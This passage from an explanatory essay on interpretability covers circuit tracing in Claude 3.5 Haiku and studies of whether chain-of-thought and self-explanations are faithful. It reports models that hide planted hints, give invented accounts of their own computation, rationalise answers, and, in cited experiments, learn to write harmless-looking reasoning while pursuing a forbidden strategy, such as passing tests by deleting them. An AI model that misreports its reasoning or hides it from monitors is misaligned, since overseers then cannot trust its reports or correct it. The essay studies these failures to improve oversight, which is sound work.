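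The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are the same for every input, so the parameters can store them. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. For the inputs 70 and 60, the candidate 17 gives a + b − c = 113, so the angle is exactly k turns. No other candidate between 0 and 112 does this.

A single frequency would leave almost no margin for error, and the network combines several. Two frequencies picked for illustration, k = 1 and k = 20, show why this helps:

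| Candidate c | Score for k = 1 | Score for k = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 18 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 23 | 0.945 | 0.925 | 1.870 |
| 34 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

With only k = 1, a tiny inaccuracy would give 18 the highest score. With both frequencies, the next-highest score is 1.870, shared by 23 and 11, and each further frequency can widen the gap from the top score.

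This account does well on the criteria above. It covers all 12,769 possible pairs of inputs with three formulas, and it is hard to vary, since changing one plus sign to a minus would describe a network that subtracts. It is also surprising, because a person would work out 130 and then subtract 113, while the network does neither. Going round the circle has the same effect as subtracting 113. Nobody could have learned this from the network's answers, because they are the same as a person's.

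The task has a short mathematical definition, though, which gave the researchers a good idea of what to look for. But the account does not apply to every network that learns the task. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Nanda's account is called "Clock", and that Zhong and colleagues proposed a different procedure, "Pizza", for some transformer designs.

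### Finding the parts of a large model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention layers move information between token positions, and its other layers process the information at each position. The units in those other layers are the obvious parts to trace, but most are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has units and therefore spreads each concept over many units.

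Sparse autoencoders are a tool for separating the concepts again. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a researcher trains a second network to encode the model's activations and reconstruct them from that code, and penalises it when too many units of the code are active at once. The second network therefore has to rebuild each activation from a few of the many available units. Many of these units turn out to correspond to a recognisable concept, and a person or another model names each one by looking at the texts that activate it most.

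The weak point is how the features are named. Šekrst and Geld point out that training rewards accurate copying from few features, whether or not a person can interpret them. A name is usually tested by how well it predicts when the feature will be active, so a name can pass even if it describes only something correlated with the feature. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that some features make almost no difference to the model's output. An explanation that relies on such features has free parameters, which makes it easy to vary.

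### From Dallas to Austin

An autoencoder identifies parts of a model's computation but doesn't show how they interact. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), published in March 2025 by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a method for tracing the interactions behind a single word of output. Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. In one example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

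The researchers first trained a readable substitute for part of the model, called a cross-layer transcoder. It imitates what the model's non-attention layers do to activations, whereas a sparse autoencoder copies the activations themselves. Each of the transcoder's features takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 on average were active at each token. Replacing the model's own units with these features produces what is called the replacement model.

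On its own, the replacement model is not a very good copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested the largest one they had built for a smaller, 18-layer model, using prompts that the original got right without being very confident. The two models' most likely next tokens matched in half the cases. The researchers therefore correct the copy for each prompt they study. They reuse the original's attention patterns, which determine what information moves between tokens, and add an "error node" to make up the difference wherever the copy and the original differ. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but because the correction guarantees this match, it is not evidence that the copy works in the same way as the original.

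The researchers then draw the attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight that connects them. Fixing the attention patterns makes each feature's input a simple sum of the strengths of its incoming arrows.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program keeps the nodes and arrows that most influence the output. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so a researcher groups those that play the same role. For example, in a prompt about a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different forms and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for completing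 the acronym, so the researchers grouped the three features together.

For the Dallas prompt, the grouped graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and another on which "Texas" and "capital" together promote "Austin". It also has a shortcut that skips these two steps. The graph is so far only a hypothesis about Haiku, because it describes the corrected copy.

The researchers fixed the groups and their names, then tested the hypothesis on Haiku. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something that was not a capital. They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas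 features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

This is strong evidence that a representation of the state played a part in the answer. If the model had gone straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", there would have been nothing in the middle to swap. The test also did not depend on anyone finding the explanation plausible, since Haiku could have kept answering "Austin". However, the account it supports is fairly coarse. It does not explain how the model gets from Dallas to Texas, and some swaps needed a stronger intervention when the researchers inserted features for places that were not American states.

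Lindsey and colleagues also tried the method on a medical question. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, pain under the right ribs, headache and raised liver enzymes, and asked Haiku which one other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. The graph showed active features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not named. The pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed these features, Haiku's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem, the other diagnosis that had been active. A doctor could use such an explanation, but this was a textbook case. In a less clear case, of a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, the graph did not show whether the model was weighing two heart conditions against each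 other.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition suits the method better than medicine does, because researchers can test a feature on every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when it activates. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the features that Haiku uses to add 36 and 59.

Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 along several parallel paths. One path works out the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates "the sum ends in 5". Another path estimates the size of the sum by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The two results combine near the end of the computation to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

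The feature for the pair 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues show why the model needs such entries. A unit adds up a contribution from each of the two numbers and responds if the total is high enough. Suppose a unit meant to detect sums of 5 responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The contributions for these two pairs add up to the same amount as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four numbers are involved. So the unit must also respond to at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, even though neither makes 5. A detector for sums therefore needs an earlier layer of detectors for particular pairs. This holds for any network built from such units, so it is one of the rare general principles of the kind that Ayonrinde and Jaburi want.

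Interventions mostly confirmed the two paths. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 6 shut down the last-digit path, left the rough size mostly intact and changed the answer to 98, as would be expected if the model had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise readers to take such arithmetic "with a grain of salt".

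The pair feature was also active in prompts that weren't arithmetic questions, including a table of astronomical measurements and a list of academic references. In the list, it was active where Haiku was about to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives a year ending in 5, because 6 plus 9 is 15. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A single part of the mechanism thus explains answers to very different prompts, although it is unknown how the model detects that a list of references requires addition.

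The researchers also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same parallel paths as before and no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately, and that it learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text. On the tracing view, this is the clearest warning against trusting plausible accounts, because the model gave the right answer and described a correct method that it hadn't used.

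### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the findings cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The researchers present these cases as existence proofs. That is a fair defence of the claim that a language model can take two steps of reasoning without writing them down, because one good example is enough to show it. The cases are less useful to someone who wants to know where a particular answer came from.

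Some of the method's failures arise because it takes the attention patterns as given. It cannot explain why the model attended to one part of the text rather than another, which is sometimes exactly what needs explaining. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces "Sally" to the earlier mention but omits why the model attended to it, presumably because "Aunt" came before "Sally" there. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to features on the text next to option B but omits how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

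Other failures come from the replacement model. When the researchers gave Haiku a garbled request for malicious software, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes. These have no incoming arrows and cannot be interpreted, so the researchers could not trace the computation any further back. The graphs also show only active features, and an inactive one can matter just as much. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer, and familiar names switch them off. To explain why the model made up a fact about someone, a researcher may need to know why those features were inactive.

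Even where the copy works, it is also uncertain how well its mechanism matches the original's. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by making the same changes in both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions), but the differences grew much larger over the following layers. They also admit that their interventions on particular circuits were coarse. They usually changed whole groups of features at once, tried several layers, and reported the layer with the largest effect. The way they intervened guaranteed some of the predicted effects on intermediate features, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's output.

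Šekrst and Geld's criticism centres on this. They argue that a graph primarily explains the substitute, much as an experiment on mice is primarily about mice, and that it applies to the original only if the two are alike in the relevant way. Matching outputs cannot establish that likeness. But they accept that the Dallas experiment reduces the problem, because Haiku itself answered "Sacramento". If the substitute had misrepresented the computation, its predictions would tend to fail in the original. They treat this kind of intervention as the best standard available.

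Šekrst and Geld also object to the labour involved. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. In its summary of the work, Anthropic put the effort at a few hours for prompts of only tens of words, and said that tracing the long chains of reasoning in modern models would require better methods and perhaps help from AI. Anthropic (2025) released the software in May 2025 for use on models with public parameters, so that others could share the work. Šekrst and Geld doubt that any of this can keep up with a model that people use billions of times a day. They see the newer tools that translate a model's activations directly into English as an attempt to get explanations without the labour, but with a weaker check.

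Better software may reduce the hours, but Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding was how complex the computation is, even for simple prompts. They say only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe it faithfully. The accounts of Dallas and of 36 + 59 are readable because people left out most of the graph. The accounts are no less true for this, but it means that tracing, which was meant to find the causes of an answer, usually yields only a selection of them. Much of what people left out was dull, such as the many features that only indicate that a prompt is about numbers.

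### When several circuits fit

A trace is supposed to show what actually happened, so it is a problem for this view when two traces disagree. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in one tiny XOR network that could each do the whole task alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a more troubling case. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same mathematical task and gave explanations of the same model that both looked valid, but they proposed inconsistent mechanisms.

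One reply is that there is a single correct explanation and researchers need better ways to recognise it. In their more philosophical paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the ideal account of a network's internal computation is unique. They favour a method called compact proofs for choosing between the accounts people actually produce. A researcher turns the explanation into a program that proves the network is correct on at least a certain share of inputs. A good explanation gives a guarantee close to the network's true accuracy with little computation. For the network that adds modulo 113, running all 12,769 pairs gives a perfect guarantee but uses no understanding, so a good explanation has to do nearly as well with less computation. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees of this kind for much larger models.

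Williams and colleagues reply that the search for one true way to divide a network rests on an assumption that other sciences gave up long ago. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real mechanism. They treat a neuron's firing as a simple event in some explanations, and in others they explain it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. On this view, researchers should judge a division by whether it helps them understand, predict and control the network for a given purpose.

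This fits some of the disagreements well. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that makes Haiku output "during". They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with that word, but found no feature that was active in all of them. They found only narrower features for different contexts, and enlarging the transcoder made these narrower still. If there is no correct level of detail, this narrowing need not be a defect. Similarly, researchers have described addition in language models as a bag of rules of thumb, as a graph in which such rules build on one another, and as a version of the Clock method. Ameisen and colleagues think these descriptions overlap a good deal, although some features they found, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, do not fit the Clock description.

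Pluralism does not help with Chughtai's and Stander's accounts, however. It allows a cell and its molecules to both be real, but these accounts describe the same steps inconsistently, so they cannot both be right. Pluralism also does not show which of the 85 circuits matter, because a circuit that could produce an answer on its own may not be the one that produced it. Interventions on the whole network can rule out some candidates, as the California swap ruled out the idea that Haiku had only a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, but they probably won't often leave just one. A user who is told that the model "first thought of Texas" should take this as a claim that has survived a good test, as scientists do with most claims about mechanisms in living things.

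### Networks that are easier to trace

Researchers can also change the network instead of improving the tools. In November 2025, OpenAI presented weight-sparse transformers, language models trained with most of their weights held at zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each unit influences only a few others and a circuit has fewer connections to trace. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, leaves the model's connections unchanged and provides a sparser description of its activations.

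The circuit that a researcher finds in a weight-sparse model consists of the model's own units and weights, so Šekrst and Geld's complaint about the replacement model does not apply. However, a network with most of its connections removed has less computing capacity than a full network of the same size. Tracing how a sparse model closes a quotation or adds two numbers also explains only that model's answers. As the Clock and Pizza methods show, another network may do the same task in a different way. For the large models whose answers people ask about, researchers still depend on a readable copy and on interventions to check it.

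## The view that the system's own stated reasons can explain the answer

Zerilli argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that automated decisions can usually be explained the way people explain human ones, in terms of what the decision-maker believed and wanted. The paper uses an example like the following. When people ask why an offender got a lenient sentence, they expect to hear that the judge believed the offender was sorry and wanted him to reform, and a scan of the judge's brain would not help them. Courts, public offices and companies already give reasons of this kind, and people who challenge a decision argue with those reasons.

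Zerilli relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three strategies, or "stances", for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance means applying the laws of physics to whatever the thing is made of. This works for everything but is seldom practical for machines or animals. The design stance means ignoring the material and considering what each part is for, as people do when they consult a diagram of a chainsaw. The intentional stance means treating the thing as a rational agent and working out what it should do, given its beliefs and desires. Dennett's favourite example was the chess computer. A player who assumes that it knows the rules, sees the board and wants to win can predict its moves far more easily than someone who starts from its circuits. This works whether or not the computer has beliefs in any deeper sense.

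Zerilli considers only explanations that help someone judge whether a decision was justified. He argues that such an explanation is often good enough if it has roughly this structure of beliefs and aims and tracks what the system does, even without a complete and faithful account of the network's computation. A refused loan applicant could dispute a reason of this kind, but not a list of scores for a network's internal features.

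The second condition, tracking, matters because an explanation can take the intentional stance and still mislead, as Kasparov's talk of Deep Blue's sense of danger misled him. Zerilli's argument leaves open who should supply the reasons. A researcher could work them out by watching the system or, with a language model, ask the system itself, since it can reply in the vocabulary that people use about one another. The argument supports relying on these replies only if they track the model's behaviour, which researchers can test.

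### Working before the answer and accounts after it

A language model can state its reasons in a chain of thought before it answers, or in a self-explanation afterwards, when someone asks why it answered as it did. The two may read alike, but the model produces them under different conditions.

A model writes one token at a time, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. By the time it reaches its answer, its input includes its own working. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A model asked for the perimeter typically writes that 25 + 144 = 169, that the third side is therefore 13 cm, and that the three sides add up to 30 cm. When it adds up the sides, it can take the 13 from the text instead of calculating it again.

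The strongest argument for trusting a machine's stated reasons is that a model must write out its working to solve some problems. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only so many successive steps before it has to produce a token. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The working is then part of the computation, much as the rows of figures on paper are part of a long multiplication. Barez and colleagues accept that this argument may hold for hard tasks. There is usually less basis for trusting people's explanations of their decisions, because nobody can observe whether the stated reasons contributed to the decision.

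A self-explanation cannot have contributed to the answer, because the answer came first. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) describes the explanation as a separate computation that starts from text already containing the question and the answer. This computation need not use whatever produced the answer. It might construct a plausible reason from the text alone, as a person reading the text could. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59 was of this kind.

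*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) goes further and claims that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. That seems too strong, because a transformer's attention layers can carry forward information from earlier activations, including those that produced the answer. The information is available to the model, but whether the model uses it is an open question.

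Even when a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning may not have produced the answer, as *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) points out. The model may settle on an answer immediately and then write an argument that leads to it.

### Planted hints

The most common test of a chain of thought is to give the model a bad reason for an answer and see whether the chain of thought mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sample multiple-choice questions in which the correct option always had the same letter. The models then often chose that letter for a new question. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

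These models did not specialise in writing out long reasoning. Two years later, Chen and colleagues tested two that did, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, by placing an answer in the prompt as a hint. The models usually adopted that answer. Barez and colleagues report that Claude acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes reports of a worse failure, in which a model wrote that it saw no hints in the question although its answer depended on one.

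In one case, researchers could compare a model's written steps with a trace of its computation. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the Dallas example, gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. As Barez and colleagues retell it, the model wrote out several steps, including one that gave a cosine as 0.8, and arrived at 4. The trace showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 because that value led to 4. Someone reading only the written steps would have thought the model had calculated the cosine.

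Models trained to reason at length mention hints more often than other models do. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found this across several kinds of hint. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training, did so 7% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports average mention rates between 39.8% and 74.6% for newer models, counting only cases in which the hint had influenced the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 66.6%.

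DeepSeek-R1 has scored roughly 39%, 59% and 67% in three studies, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the hints and on who judges the working. *Lie to Me* also reports wide variation within one model. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96.4% of hints about how the question was graded, but only 24.2% of hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. So it makes little sense to ask how faithful a model's working is in general. Hints labelled "unethical" were among those mentioned most, so it would be wrong to assume that models leave out only what looks bad. These hints may be mentioned so often because they are too explicit for the working to avoid easily.

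Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling a model's working unfaithful merely because it doesn't mention a hint. A model's computation runs along many paths at once, while its working is a single line of prose, so the working has to leave things out. Omitting a hint may make the account incomplete without making it false. They gave three small models hints from a "Stanford professor", from hidden-looking data tags, or from black squares next to the suggested option. By the usual standard, at least 80% of the working was unfaithful. In another test, they replaced the same working with three dots, and the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. The working had evidently affected the answer in those cases, although it never mentioned the hint.

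Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the working repeatedly and estimated how likely it was that at least one of several attempts would mention the hint. For the professor's hint, one model reached nearly 90% with 16 attempts, and the other two stayed below 50%. For the tags and the squares, more attempts made little difference. They take the rise for the professor's hint as a sign of incompleteness. But a user normally reads only one attempt. If each attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87^16), but a user who read one attempt would still see no mention of it in about seven cases out of eight. The result shows that the model can produce the missing reason, which is useful to someone who wants to train it to do so, but it doesn't make a single transcript more informative.

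Their last argument rests on the finding that working that never mentions the hint can still carry part of the hint's effect to the answer. Suppose the professor favours option B, and the model then writes only about the points that support B. Those points are its reasons in the sense that the answer depends on them, but the reader doesn't learn why the model passed over the points against B. Zaman and Srivastava would call this account incomplete. Barez and colleagues would call it unfaithful, because they think a faithful account must disclose every critical cause. Much of the dispute is about the meaning of "faithful". Under either definition, a patient can't learn from such an account whether the model weighed her case or deferred to a name in her notes.

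### Contradictions without a hint

Critics could object that planted hints are designed to mislead the model and that ordinary questions would be a better test. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models pairs of ordinary questions in which one correct answer is yes and the other is no, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. They wrote 4,834 pairs on subjects such as places, books and films, removed ambiguous ones, and collected ten answers to each question.

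Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, was asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered no. Asked instead whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrote that the two places are on different continents, so neither is south of the other in any meaningful way, and again answered no. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 99% of the time to the first and 63% of the time to the second. Each argument might seem plausible alone, but together they suggest that something other than the geography led the model to answer no.

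A model that guesses will also contradict itself sometimes. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model did much worse on one question than on the other (a gap of at least 50 percentage points), its answers to similar questions leaned towards yes or no, and its errors leaned the same way. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04% (two pairs). Giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet far more room to think raised its rate slightly. With more room, it invented reasons for answering yes or no to some questions that it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

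Changing the order of the names may change which facts a model recalls, so some of this may be honest reasoning from the wrong facts. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled this out. They think rationalisation is more likely because the changes were so systematic and because they could partly predict which answer the model favoured from its activations before it began reasoning.

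The low rates for the better models are encouraging, but the test only catches stated reasons that lead to contradictions. A model that answers both questions correctly passes even if its stated reasons had nothing to do with its answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also looks at cases without a standard planted hint, and finds many in which the model's working includes no false cause but still doesn't help a reader predict what the model will do.

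### Whether the answer comes before the argument

If a model's written reasoning is part of the computation that produces its answer, interfering with the reasoning should change the answer. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model answer from what was left. If that answer already matched the final one, the remaining sentences probably came after the decision. They add that these sentences may still be faithful, since a person who decides quickly can give the true reasons later.

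In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to find the point at which nine open models form their answers internally. After each reasoning step, they used the logit lens, which applies a model's last operation to its intermediate activations to get probabilities for the next word. They counted the model as committed once the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and compared this with whether the answer had yet appeared in the text. Across seven sets of reasoning problems, the two matched on an average of 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches they detected, the internal signal had stopped changing while the model went on writing.

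Mismatches can occur even when the working is sound, because a model that leans towards the right answer early and then checks it will produce many of them. A threshold of 0.3 also counts a leaning as a commitment, although Li and colleagues found similar results for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5. Their stronger evidence is that replacing the steps written after the answer had settled changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. A reader who took those steps for deliberation would be wrong about when the model decided. The amount of such text also varies greatly by task. For one model on a set of explicit logic puzzles, signal and text agreed on 91% of steps, while for another on a set of planning problems, they agreed on only 4%.

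Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that the text matters more as problems get harder. They took problems that the model Gemma-2-9B had solved correctly, changed one step of its working, such as a 2 to a 7 in a sum, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue. The model could carry on as if the error weren't there, correct it openly ("wait, the problem says 3, not 7"), or follow it to a wrong answer.

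| Problem set | Share the model solves normally | Share of planted errors it followed |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison is not quite fair, because the errors planted in school mathematics were changed numbers, while the other errors were misleading sentences. Jia and Mu therefore tested the missing combinations. The model followed 6.5% of misleading sentences in school mathematics but 64.5% of changed numbers in hard arithmetic, so the problem's difficulty mattered much more than the kind of error. A second model showed the same pattern. In a third, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, planted errors did less damage throughout.

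These results partly support the argument from necessary computation. On easy problems, the written working has little effect on the answer, so it tells a reader little about where the answer came from. On hard problems, the model uses what it has written. Even then, the experiment shows only that the text influences the answer, not that it includes everything else that did. The working for the trigonometry problem above, for example, leads to the answer step by step but leaves out why it takes those steps.

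There is also evidence that the words in a model's written reasoning matter less than the extra computation they allow. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved problems they had previously failed when researchers let them produce meaningless tokens such as dots, particularly after special training. The extra tokens give the network more passes in which to compute, but the dots don't show what it computed. If ordinary written reasoning helps partly for the same reason, some of the model's reasoning is missing from the text even when the text looks complete.

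### Whether imperfect working is still worth reading

Barez and colleagues set four requirements for a chain of thought to count as a faithful explanation. Each step must matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the result. The conclusion must depend on the stated steps and not on an unstated cause. The chain must include every critical cause, though not every calculation. The reasoning must also be sound, though they describe this requirement as less strict because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

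In one example, a model gives the right answer but its working is wrong. It miscalculates the third side of a triangle as 16 cm, then a few lines later adds 13 cm to the other two sides. Anyone who followed the written steps would get the wrong perimeter, so the model must have found the 13 cm in a way it did not write down.

Barez and colleagues worry about how much other research trusts chains of thought. They had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought. In 21.7% of them, the method or the safety argument relied on the chain of thought as a true account of the model's computation. Among the 35 papers on medicine, 14 did so. The overall percentage is approximate because most of the classifying was automatic, but the researchers also checked the papers on medicine and two other high-stakes fields by hand.

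Defenders of this view don't need the working to be faithful throughout. It can help someone monitor a model for cheating even if it reveals the plan only some of the time. If a model writes that it will make the tests pass by deleting them, its overseer has good reason to look at the tests, whatever else the text omits. Working that shows no sign of cheating is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Barez and colleagues agree that chains of thought are useful for monitoring and want developers to keep using them, so they disagree with the defenders less than their title suggests. They also point out how monitoring could fail. In experiments by Baker and colleagues, models whose training reward penalized suspicious working learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing the forbidden strategy.

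Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating a model's reasons as arguments. In a hospital, the model could set out the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the doctor would decide. The doctor can check whether the patient has a fever and whether fever points to an infection without knowing how the model came up with the point. This approach seems right whenever the reader can judge the argument and makes the decision. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the system did. A bank's model might reject an applicant because of her address but give her debts as the reason. Even if her debts were a good reason to reject her, she would have been misled about why she was rejected. Herrewijnen and colleagues also hold that people cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and studies they cite found that people often find a model's explanation persuasive when the model's answer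 is wrong.

This standard may be too high, since people also give false accounts of their own choices. Barez and colleagues reply that we check what people in important positions tell us against documents and other evidence, but often don't check a model's stated reasoning in this way. They add that developers can inspect a model's activations, while a court can't inspect a witness's brain. The first reply seems more useful because it suggests treating a model's reasons like testimony, which we neither ignore nor accept without corroboration.

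### Teaching models to explain themselves

The results so far come from models not trained specifically to report the causes of their answers. There is some evidence that larger models explain themselves better. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten models classify a text, for example as a good or bad film review, and then edit it as little as possible so that their own classification would change. They fed the edited text back to the same model and counted the explanation as faithful if the classification changed. The share of faithful explanations rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

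The models ranged from about 1 billion to just over 70 billion parameters, a little more than six doublings, so the trend cannot continue for long before it reaches 100%. The measure is also generous, because replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" would change almost any reader's verdict on a review, and a model can make that edit without knowing anything about itself. Kalyvas and colleagues found that asking the model to identify its key reasons before editing brought its edits closer to the words that people had marked as important, but did not make them any better at changing its classification. The explanations looked more sensible but were, if anything, less faithful. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the chains of thought of larger models are less faithful. Larger models may be better at finding the words that matter without being more likely to use the arguments they write.

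Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models directly to explain their answers faithfully. In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say why. It answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. When the researchers insert the word "secretly", the model answers that Jordan wants to take credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention "secretly". If the insertion had not affected the answer, the explanation should leave it out. The training rewarded explanations that met this standard.

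The score is the correlation, over many questions, between whether the inserted words changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned them. A model that always or never mentions the inserted words scores zero. Training raised the score from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on kinds of question not used in training. If half the insertions change the answer and half the explanations mention the inserted words, a score of 0.664 means that the explanation mentions the words when they changed the answer, and omits them when they did not, in about 83% of cases.

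Cheah and colleagues also used ordinary training by example to teach a model to predict which insertions would change its answer. The model learned to do this well but still left those insertions out of its explanations, so identifying an influence and reporting it when asked for reasons seem to be separate skills. The improvement also carried over poorly from one type of insertion to another. A model that had learned to report stray words mostly did not report a user's stated opinion. This is a serious limit, because the causes people most want to hear about are those that nobody thought to include in the training.

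Such training might only teach a model to recite explanations that were true of it when the training began. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Introspective Coupling*. They recorded whether a model changed its answer when they removed a hint, and trained it to state this correctly while keeping its other behaviour close to what it had been. The behaviour still drifted a little, so some of the explanations in the training data were no longer true of the model. They could then check whether the model's statements matched its old or new behaviour on new questions where the two differed.

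The model's explanations usually matched its new behaviour. They did so in 79% of such cases on multiple-choice questions with a hint, 82% when the model judged people's conduct in stories from Reddit, and 63% when the question was whether it would refuse a request. Nobody had given the model examples of its new behaviour to describe. When the researchers stopped holding that behaviour in place, it drifted further and the effect reversed.

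Guo and colleagues then copied activations from one prompt into another. The copies that shifted the model's answer tended to shift its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the restraint. This suggests that the model used some of the same internal information to answer and to explain. It is the best evidence in these studies that a self-explanation can be more than a guess an outside observer could make. But the task was narrow, since the model only had to state whether and how its answer would change without a passage the researchers had chosen. They do not claim that models are aware of their own thinking or have complete access to their own computation.

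### When a transcript leaves out a cause

Eftekharizadeh tested whether models give the real cause of an answer when they explain it. Before each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions, he added a sentence saying that an expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. In the three models of his main comparison, the sentence raised the rate of that wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. He then asked these models, and a fourth that he added, why they had chosen the option. Three of the four gave the expert's view as their reason in at most 1.8% of cases, and the other did so in 6.4%.

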